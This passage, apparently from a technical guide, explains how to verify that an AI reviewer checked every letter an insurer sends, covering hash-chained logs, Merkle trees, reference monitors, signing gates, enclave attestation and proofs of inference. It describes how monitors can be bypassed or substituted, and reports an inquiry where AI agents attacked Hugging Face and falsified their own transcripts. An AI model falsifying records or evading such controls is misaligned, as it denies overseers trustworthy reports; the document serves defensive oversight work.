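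A chain also doesn't reveal whether someone has cut off its end. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its log passes verification even if the latest entries, or all of them, are missing. If the manager deleted entry 4, the chain would end in 448 and every remaining hash would still be correct. The lodged hash, 093, would expose the deletion because the shortened log wouldn't contain it.

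### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check one entry in a hash chain against the last hash, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes each of the insurer's four entries, then combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into a new hash and does the same for entries 3 and 4. It then combines those two hashes into a single hash, the root, which depends on all four entries.

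To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the insurer provides that entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. Anyone can recompute the root from these and compare it with the root that the insurer lodged. Each further level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof, so a month of 10,000 letters needs only 14 hashes. A customer could confirm that the record of her letter was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

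*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-based log for an untrusted log keeper. Auditors challenge the log keeper to prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The insurer's log keeper could add April's records, but it couldn't replace March's without failing the consistency challenge.

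Certificate Transparency applies these ideas in public. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and public logs list the certificates so that a website's owner can spot any issued without permission. Each log signs and publishes its root. Auditors can compare the roots they receive to detect a log that shows different versions to different people.

The insurer could try the same trick by keeping one log for the regulator and another for its auditor, and giving each a separate series of hashes. If it had to publish its root hashes in one public log, the regulator and auditor could check that their logs matched. The letters and decision records would stay private.

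### What an intact log leaves open

Correct hashes don't show that a log is complete. If a department sends letters to the post room without review, the log has no decision records for those letters, but every hash in it is still correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does.

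In Zhao's email example, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail system delivered four from the agent's account. Zhao also gives a general proof. Two versions of March could leave the same log. In one, a person approved every email. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and didn't record it. An auditor who has only the log can't tell the two apart, and so can't establish that a person approved every email. The auditor needs a record that the operator doesn't control, such as a count from an outside email provider.

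Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agent records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. This result is also a reason for caution about *Mandato*'s claim that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. The claim can apply, at most, to decisions that went through *Mandato*'s own software.

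A log can contain entries that were false when written. Suppose a settings file names version 12 of the rules, but the reviewer has loaded version 11. Every record will then contain the wrong version, and the hash chain will preserve the mistake. A dishonest operator could also write "pass" in place of "fail" before computing the hash. Frequent lodging makes this harder, because the insurer would have to falsify the entry before it knew which letters would lead to complaints.

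A record with "figures: pass" shows that the reviewer returned a pass, but not that it really checked the figures. If the record also contains the hash of the right customer file, it rules out a fault like May's. It still can't show that the model used the file, since a document can be in a model's prompt without affecting its output.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

Somebody also has to read the log, and a very large one may need AI readers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. The inquiry, in August, relied heavily on AI readers.

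Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI, over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process). Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels.

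The investigators couldn't read all this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and they took no payment for the work.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this set, and OpenAI provided a broader one of 1,196 for the third visit. To test how complete the broader set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

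Most transcripts were missing a little activity, and some appeared to stop early, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the board activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some cases they already knew about. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, and they detected no case in which an agent had succeeded in changing or deleting entries afterwards, but they couldn't rule out either possibility.

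A hash chain alone wouldn't have exposed the falsified entries, because they were already false when they entered the transcripts. Records written by software are better evidence than an agent's own account only while the agent can't interfere with them. The insurer should run its logging software on a separate machine that neither the working agent nor the reviewer can access.

**The AI readers.** The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, without questioning it. (Albergotti's article has "sometimes", but the report has "often".)

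One analysis agent described an episode without making clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewed the episode and thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the conduct.

Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it.

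The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators spot-checked what they could but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. They expect that errors remain, and they think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. Greenblatt, quoted by Albergotti, "semi-jokingly" called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation". The investigators also say that they could not have done an inquiry like this in the time available without AI, and that better prompts improved the results somewhat.

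The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which set the dates the inquiry covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

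The insurer's log should be much easier to read because most of it is fixed fields. A short program can list every letter the gate released after a failed rule, every blank customer file and every record without a rule-set version. A person could read 200 random records in about ten hours, at three minutes each. An AI reader would be most useful for the reviewer's written reasons, and it should run on a different model from the reviewer. It should also receive the letter, the policy and the customer's file, so it can judge the letter before it sees the reviewer's explanation.

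## Whether every output passes through the reviewer

An intact log can still omit letters, so an outsider has to look beyond it to test coverage. Coverage holds for a month if the reviewer approved every letter before the insurer sent it, and each customer received exactly the approved text.

The insurer also has to state what counts as an output. A promise that "every letter is checked" doesn't cover a text message from the same working agent telling a customer that her floor is insured. A regulator should therefore ask the insurer to list every channel the agent can use to reach customers and to say which ones the reviewer covers.

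### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that nothing can avoid comes from early computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. The report set three requirements:

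- Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, because its decisions would then be worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The insurer's old print setting posted any letter after 48 hours, which let letters out against the reviewer's verdict. Under the rule about skipping, that made the setting part of the mechanism, so it should have been tested as carefully as the reviewer.

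Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how hard the requirements are to meet. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because the hardware mostly suspended it while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

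The report also gave little weight to failed break-ins. If a team of testers can't get into a system, its security is still unknown, since a better team might succeed. By the same reasoning, a year without a complaint about an unreviewed letter wouldn't establish that the insurer's reviewer checked every letter.

The three requirements are still in official use. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces them from the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, and Gouvernement du Québec's *AC-25* (2026) gives them in French. The NIST control isn't in the standard minimum set for any level of system, so an organisation has to choose to adopt it.

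### Which requirements a language model can meet

Whether the system always invokes the reviewer depends on the release gate and the insurer's network, and very little on the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Ring-0 by Default*, 2026) audited defences for AI agents against Anderson's requirements. They found that rules in the working agent's own prompt meet none of the requirements, because the agent may fail to follow the rules and hostile text in the same prompt can override them. A check outside the agent can meet the requirement that it always be invoked, but only for the paths it covers.

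Protecting the reviewer from tampering is harder. The insurer can keep the reviewer's software and rule set where the working agent can't change them, but the reviewer has to read the agent's letter, and text in the letter could sway its verdict. Li and colleagues argue this point but didn't try to write text that would win approval for a harmful action. They did test how reviewers handle breakdowns, by replaying five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, to the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code. Both reviewers blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

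A language model fails the size requirement. It consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule about slow leaks in them or test every letter the model might receive. Li and colleagues count a monitor as only partly verifiable if its correctness depends on a model. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that such monitors can't give formal guarantees, because their answers are probabilistic and hostile text can influence them.

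Sistla and colleagues propose Tether as an alternative for coding agents. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and applies written rules to those effects. If the rules allow all of them, Tether makes the changes to the real file system, and otherwise it discards them. The researchers wrote the rules in a language that lets a computer check proofs about them, and proved, for example, that adding other rules can't bypass a required one. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other.

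That scope excludes attacks that depend purely on meaning, and a false promise of cover is wrong only in its meaning, so the insurer still needs a language model to judge the letter. But it can leave enforcement to a small conventional program that only has to check whether the letter has been approved for release. That program can come much closer to meeting Anderson's requirements than the model can.

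The program also needs somewhere to hold letters. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling what agents send and change, includes a monitor that can hold an outgoing request and release it later. A monitor that must answer at once can't wait for more information, so it must sometimes refuse legitimate work or release an attack. The monitor in *Kairos* checks every input and output, but the design assumes that the monitor is small and tamperproof.

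*Janus* (2026), another design for agents, holds effects in an outbox until the verdict. One of its two interfaces rejects any plan in which an irreversible step would run before its verdict, but the other can let such a step run. For the insurer, the irreversible step is sending a letter, so every route to the mail server has to follow the first interface's rule.

### How guardscope measures coverage

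An operator may wrongly believe that it has closed every route around its control. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) describe a tool they built to find out which of an agent's actions a control really checks. They list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight designs for placing a control. One design has no control. The other seven put the control in front of the agent's software, inside that software, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system that programs use to reach files and the network.

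They worked out on paper which routes each placement could check, then ran 15 test actions under each design. They treated the control's decision records as claims, which guardscope checked against a separate sensor's record of kernel activity. An action that took effect without a decision record counted as bypassed. Guardscope accepted a recorded refusal only when the kernel records contained no sign of the action. Before each run, the control had to refuse one forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would have made the results look worse than they were.

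In theory, five of the 15 routes would escape any combination of controls placed above the kernel. A kernel-level control could check at least 13 routes, a control inside the agent's software five, and the simplest control in front of that software only one. These counts leave out routes where the answer depends on the installation. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products, mostly from documentation alone, and found that most use the narrower placements.

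In the test runs, a control inside the agent's software and another in front of it together left eight of the 15 actions unchecked. The inside control alone missed the same eight, so adding the second control gave the operator more information about some actions but didn't check any new ones. The kernel-level control also left eight unchecked, because the product covered fewer kinds of operation than a control in that position could. But the other two controls had checked seven of those eight. By these counts, all three together would have checked 14 of the 15.

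The study's 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other eleven come from analysis alone. The actions were scripted replays with no language model running, so the runs are repeatable but don't show how often a real agent would take an unchecked route. The study counts an action as "checked" if it reached the control, so a control that approved every action it received could still score well.

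A kernel-level control can record that a program opened a connection, but it can't read the letter and compare it with the policy, so the insurer can't solve its problem by moving the reviewer into the kernel. The insurer can instead block the routes that bypass the reviewer. In some of the guardscope runs, a network block stopped two actions that never reached the control, and the kernel's records confirmed this. The insurer could similarly allow the working agent's machine to connect only to the customer database and the queue of drafts, so that the agent can't email a customer directly.

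### Comparing the log with an independent count

The insurer can check its own letters the same way, using the mail server's records instead of the kernel's. Suppose it now emails its letters, and in September the mail server sent 10,000 of them while the reviewer's log has 9,940 verdicts. Each verdict is about one text, so at least 60 of the letters have no verdict.

The true number of failures may be higher, because some of the 9,940 verdicts may have been to block a letter. The insurer can check by hashing each email the server sent and looking for that hash in the log. Suppose 150 of the verdicts were to block, and someone had copied the old 48-hour setting to the mail server.

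| Verdict with the same hash | Letters sent | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9,790 | The reviewer released this text |
| Block | 150 | The refusal did not hold |
| None | 60 | The log has no review of this text |

Comparing the totals reveals only the 60, while matching the hashes reveals 210 letters that should not have left. Redrafts can hide even those 60, because each draft gets its own verdict. If the log also held verdicts on 300 rejected drafts that never left, it would contain 10,240 verdicts for 10,000 letters, and comparing the totals would not reveal a problem. The insurer should also compare times, because a verdict recorded after the letter left couldn't have stopped it.

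A verdict may be missing because a department sent the letters directly, the logging software failed after a proper review, or someone changed the text after the review so that its hash no longer matches. The insurer can review the 60 letters now and correct any mistakes, but that won't establish whether the reviewer checked them in September. Until the insurer finds other evidence of that check, it shouldn't count the letters as covered.

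The insurer controls its own mail server and could delete 60 entries from that record too. A regulator therefore needs an outside count, such as an email provider's delivery records or, for paper letters, the postal company's invoices. An invoice gives only a total, so it can reveal a shortfall but can't identify the missing letters. Each count can also miss messages. For example, the email provider's records don't include emails sent through a different provider.

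The regulator could instead ask customers for the letters they received and look each one up in the log. This needs no records from the insurer's suppliers, but small samples often miss rare failures. If 60 letters in 10,000 have no verdict, a random sample of 50 has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. A sample of 500 raises the chance to 95%.

### Sending only what the reviewer has signed

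A count finds unreviewed letters only after customers have received them. A stronger design has the mail server refuse to send any letter without a valid digital signature from the reviewer. Creating the signature requires a secret key, but checking it requires only the matching public key, so the mail server can verify approvals without being able to create them.

1. The reviewer returns a verdict to release the letter.
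2. A small signing program hashes the complete email, including the address and any attachments, and signs the hash with the secret key.
3. The mail server computes the hash again from the email that it is about to send, and checks the signature with the public key.
4. If the hashes match, the signature is valid and no earlier email has used this approval, the server sends the email. Otherwise it holds it.

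This also ensures that the text sent is the text reviewed. Suppose the reviewer approved the kitchen-floor letter with the correct offer of £2,050, and a fault then restored the earlier draft with £2,150. The hash of that draft would differ from the signed one, so the server would hold the letter. The server would also hold the letter if the address changed, so an approved letter couldn't go to the wrong customer. Adding a standard footer after the review would change the hash too, so the insurer has to finish the formatting before the review.

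*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a working version for agent actions in general. An approval covers one exact action, expires after a short time and works only once. The software at the gate rebuilds the description of the action from what it will send, because a hash supplied by the sender might belong to a different text. In a test that wrote 4,800 files to cloud storage, the stored contents all matched the approved hashes. With the approval already prepared, the final check took less than 12 milliseconds in at least 95% of attempts, a negligible delay for a letter. Wang works for the company behind the design and ran this test on a deployment the company operated, and the report hasn't been peer reviewed.

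The single-use rule prevents someone from resending an approved letter after the customer's policy has changed. But Wang points out that two gates with separate records of used approvals could each accept the same approval. If the insurer runs two mail servers, they need to share one record.

Wang also leaves full coverage to whoever deploys the system, since a gate can't stop a letter that never reaches it. The insurer still has to close other routes, and an independent count can detect any it missed. The insurer can also publish a list of the servers allowed to send email in its name and ask other companies' mail systems to reject messages from anywhere else.

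**Who holds the key.** Only the separate signing program should hold the signing key. That program accepts verdicts only from the reviewer's software and signs a letter only after a readable verdict to release it. The working agent must not be able to use the key, or it could approve its own letters. The mail server and the departments that send letters shouldn't have it either, since a manager with 180 late letters could then sign the whole batch. Even the reviewer's language model shouldn't see the key, because hostile text in a letter might cause the model to reveal it.

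Claims handlers who approve doubtful letters need their own keys, so that anyone reading the log can tell their decisions from the reviewer's. *Janus* has a similar rule for human approvals. The participant who passes on a person's answer signs it, and the operator can bar agents from this role.

These arrangements protect the insurer against its own agent and careless staff, but a regulator also has to consider a dishonest insurer. If the insurer controls the signing program, it can sign letters that no reviewer has read. An outside company could hold the key, but it would have to know that each letter had really been reviewed before signing it. The alternative is hardware that signs only when a particular program has run, which requires the same platform-signed proof used to show that a program has run.

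Signatures can still help people outside the insurer. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype in which the recipient of an AI system's output recomputes its hash and checks the signature against a trusted list of keys. If the insurer attached its signatures to its emails, a customer or regulator could check a letter without access to the log. An unsigned letter that could be shown to come from the insurer would be evidence that it had bypassed the reviewer. In the prototype, the organisation that deploys the AI system signs the output, so a valid signature shows where the text came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is safe or follows any policy.

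### If the reviewer approves everything

Perfect coverage alone doesn't protect customers, because the insurer could achieve it with a useless reviewer. A program that answered "release" to every letter would produce 10,000 verdicts and 10,000 valid signatures, and every hash would match. Coverage still matters because even an accurate reviewer protects only the customers whose letters reach it.

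Suppose tests have found that the reviewer misses 5% of rule-breaking letters. In one month 200 letters break a rule, and 30 of them come from a department that sends its letters without review. The reviewer misses 5% of the other 170, which is eight or nine, so about 38 rule-breaking letters reach customers. That is 19% of the 200, nearly four times the rate in the tests. Even sound tests could mislead the regulator, because they cover only letters that the reviewer received. Unreviewed letters may also be worse than average if staff send the difficult ones directly to save time.

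A log with no refusals would be weak evidence that a reviewer approves everything, because even a perfect reviewer would release most letters. If 200 letters in 10,000 break a rule, a perfect reviewer releases the other 9,800, or 98%.

The insurer can get better evidence by borrowing guardscope's pre-run test. Every morning, staff could queue a letter promising to rebuild a customer's house because of a dripping tap, addressed to a mailbox they control. The reviewer should block it, and the mailbox should still be empty three days later, after the 48-hour setting would have sent it. A program that approves everything would fail on the first day, as would a mail server that sends letters without waiting for a verdict.

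## Proving that the stated reviewer ran

When the contractor moved the insurer to a smaller, cheaper model in July, coverage stayed the same, because every letter still had a verdict and a valid signature. The smaller model would probably also have blocked the morning test letter about the dripping tap. But the execution claim, that the stated reviewer ran on this output with the stated rule set, was no longer true.

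An operator can also make this claim false by skipping the reviewer and having a short program write "release" in the log. Or it can run the right model with weaker rules, perhaps by adding an instruction to release borderline letters.

The usual motive for substituting a model is money. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues warn that companies may secretly run smaller models to cut costs. A provider can also save money less visibly through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Substitution can also happen without any plan to deceive. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider may redirect requests to another version of a model when the right one is busy.

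The insurer may also be deceived. If it rents the reviewer's model from another company, it sends that company a letter and gets text back, but can't see which model wrote the text. The regulator then has reason to doubt both the insurer and the company that supplies the model.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that runs code the computer's owner cannot alter without being detected. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out. An attestation is a statement signed by the hardware or the cloud platform that identifies the program that ran and the data it ran on.

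Suppose the insurer publishes its reviewer program, including its rule set, and runs it on the kitchen-floor letter in a trusted execution environment.

1. As the program loads, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The measurement changes if anyone alters a line of code or a word of the rules.
2. The program reviews the letter and computes a second hash, Hash(input, response). The input is the letter, the policy and the customer's file, and the response is the verdict.
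3. The platform puts both hashes into one document and signs it with a key that the insurer can't reach.
4. The regulator checks the signature with the platform's public key. It then hashes the published program and compares the result with the measurement, and does the same for the letter, the documents and the verdict.

If the insurer had skipped the reviewer, it would have no signed document for this letter. Weaker rules would change the measurement, and a different letter or verdict would change the second hash. The regulator also has to read the published code, or have someone else read it, to confirm that the program hashes what it received and what it returned.

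The measurement covers only what the platform loaded at the start. If the program fetches its rules from a database afterwards, the insurer can change the rules without changing the measurement. The rules therefore have to be part of the measured program, or the program has to hash them when it fetches them and include that hash in the signed document. The same applies to a model loaded after the start.

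An attestation proves that a run took place, but not that it was the only run. Because a model may give different verdicts on the same letter, the insurer could run the stated reviewer repeatedly until it approved a bad letter, then keep only the last attestation. The program could number its runs so that a regulator would notice if any were missing, as long as a restart didn't reset the count.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

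In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working system for a similar problem. A developer runs a private agent as an online service and claims that a public guardrail (a filter or reviewer) checks its replies. Users can't see inside the service, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

One solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The platform measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. The agent can reach a language model only through a local relay, which applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. Users can therefore verify the guardrail without seeing the private agent.

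The test agent was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans tasks, uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. It ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. The researchers tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's harm classifier, and Loki, which picks out the factual claims in a reply and checks them by searching the web.

They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. This confirms that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but the trials didn't include an attempt to break into the enclave or to bypass the guardrail from inside it.

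The enclave slowed the guardrails and the agent's replies by 25 to 38%. For example, Llama Guard's check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5, which are acceptable delays for a letter.

The hourly cost was 18.5 times as high, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave must hold the whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. But the machine still costs only about $140 a month, or 1.4 cents for each of the insurer's 10,000 letters, before any charge for the model.

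### Why it is not a proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, partly because the guardrail makes mistakes. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, for an F1 score of 0.56. It missed the other 46% of the unsafe content, and a valid attestation could have accompanied every miss.

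Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise on a private copy until some harmful wording gets through. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that shows users a valid proof along with misleading advice. The agent could also attack the wrapper if a flaw let it run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompt text, which can't execute, into the measured program.

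Another gap in the experiment was that the enclave didn't contain Llama Guard 3. The guardrail's code called the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models. The attestation therefore covered the code that made the call but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust outside services, and note that the code can at least confirm that it has reached the genuine service. But a genuine service can still run the wrong model. If the insurer copied this arrangement and its model host switched to a smaller model in July, every attestation would remain valid.

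The Telegram demonstration also left the user's question out of the signed hash, so the same proof would be valid for the same reply to a different question. The insurer couldn't accept this because its reviewer often responds with only the word "release", and a signed "release" that wasn't tied to a letter would be valid for any letter.

### If the rules or the model are secret

Jin and colleagues' method requires a public guardrail, but an operator may have good reasons to keep its guardrail secret. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could tailor their applications to the model and neglect the science.

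In Bicakci's design, the agency hashes its approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. It signs a list of these hashes, called the reference manifest, and publishes it in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. For each application, a trusted execution environment produces a signed record containing the measurement, the time and the result, with hashes of the original file, the text the model received and the output. An auditor can compare the record with the manifest without seeing the scoring rules.

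The agency removes hidden instructions from each application before the text enters the protected area. An auditor should repeat this step on the original file, because the same software could also remove a paragraph that would have changed the score. Bicakci proposes an architecture but gives no measured costs for it.

If the insurer adopts this design and nobody outside the company has read its rules, a matching hash shows only that the rules haven't changed. It doesn't show that they are adequate, because the hash would also match if the only rule were "release every letter". The regulator would still learn that the insurer hadn't applied different rules to one group of customers or rewritten them after a complaint.

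The proof becomes much more useful once someone the regulator trusts has read the rules. An examiner could read version 12 in confidence and confirm its hash. Every later attestation with that hash would show that the reviewer applied the rules the examiner had read. Bicakci argues that an independent body should keep the manifest, since an agency that keeps its own can approve whatever it is running.

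**Testing a secret model.** Nobody can judge a model by reading its weights, so an examiner has to test it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without revealing the model. The model's owner encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the test questions, and only the enclave holds the key that decrypts them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, the enclave confirms that the loaded model has the same hash and attaches an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. Unlike the Llama Guard experiment, this method covers the weights.

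Their prototype was slow because the enclaves couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. It ran a quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B at 1.84 tokens a second, while a GPU ran the fuller version at 202. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. That makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches the price of the processor without an enclave.)

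Newer GPUs have a protected mode of their own. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. The protection cut output by less than 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with one request at a time. Most of the slowdown in the prototype therefore came from running without a GPU.

All these designs depend on the company that makes the hardware or runs the platform. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the outside party has to trust the chip maker's master keys and built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from details such as timing. Anyone who extracted a signing key could forge an attestation for a program that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware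 could then expose the weights and the test questions.

### Proving the computation with mathematics

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on a chip maker. Inference means running a model to get an output. The operator publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the model's weights. For each output, the operator then produces a proof that this model generated this text from this prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

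The checker can verify the computation without repeating it. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the operator claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random column of numbers, say (3, 5). Multiplying B by this column gives (45, 61), and multiplying A by the result gives (167, 379). Multiplying C by (3, 5) also gives (167, 379), so the claim passes. If the operator had put 23 in place of 22, multiplying C by (3, 5) would have given (172, 379), and the claim would have failed.

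For large tables this takes far less work than a full multiplication, and an operator who can't predict the random numbers has almost no chance of passing with a false table. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks. In these systems, the operator has to commit to all the intermediate numbers with hashes before it learns the random choices, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

Until recently, this was too slow for a letter reviewer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another took 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for a text of 2,000 tokens.

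*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a large improvement. On one GPU, Sable proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If a letter, its documents and the verdict fit into 4,096 tokens, the insurer could prove all 10,000 reviews for $640 a month, using one GPU for about 257 hours. If long policies brought each review to 16,384 tokens, the work would take about 1,100 GPU-hours a month and need two GPUs. Solberg works for the company that built Sable, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

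Each 4,096-token proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. A regulator could manage this, but few customers would download a proof that large. *NanoZK* (2026) describes much smaller proofs, under 4 kilobytes for each part of a model layer. It measured complete layers only up to a sixth of the width of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and projected the results for wider ones.

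Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The insurer would produce that many in two months, so Sable suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. According to Song, its proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the same prompt. By default it proves only one output token, which might be enough for a pass or fail. Its published tests used stretches of 1,024 tokens, which are too short for a letter with a full policy.

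Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, but these proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable therefore makes its proofs for a whole-number version of the model. On a standard text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. An insurer that wanted such proofs would have to use the whole-number version as its actual reviewer and retest its accuracy. If it ran the ordinary version and made proofs afterwards, it would sometimes be unable to prove a verdict that the reviewer had really given.

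Proofs made afterwards have another weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes proofs of selected parts of a computation, notes that a proof of a replay isn't evidence that the original run took place. The insurer could send its letters unreviewed and run the model only when the regulator asked for proof. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require the insurer to lodge the verdict's hash with it before releasing each letter.

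Song's own design leaves the ordinary model running and proves random samples of its calculations, allowing for normal rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, which take more computation to prove.

### Re-running a sample of verdicts

An auditor can also take 200 decision records, run the stated model on the same prompts and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. This requires no special hardware, and the insurer only has to keep its records. However, the same model often gives different text on the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs.

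Rounding can make the same language model give different outputs for the same input. On a computer that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. The order of additions inside a language model depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and everything after that token may then differ.

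Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking the operator's output one token at a time instead of comparing whole texts. The auditor feeds the output back into the stated model and calculates, at each position, which token the model would have picked given the operator's text up to that point. Many systems add randomness when they choose tokens, so the auditor has to use the same seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly.

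A substituted model produces more and larger mismatches. The method separated a heavily quantised copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the auditor and operator used different GPUs, because honest runs then differed more too.

A reviewer's output may contain very little to compare. If the insurer skipped the model and had a short program write "pass" four times for every letter, every token would match on a good letter, because the stated model would have written the same thing. If 2% of letters break a rule, a random sample of 200 contains about four on which the stated model's output should differ. The quotations that the insurer's reviewer has to give for each promise make skipping the model harder to hide, because it is hard to predict which words the model would quote without running it.

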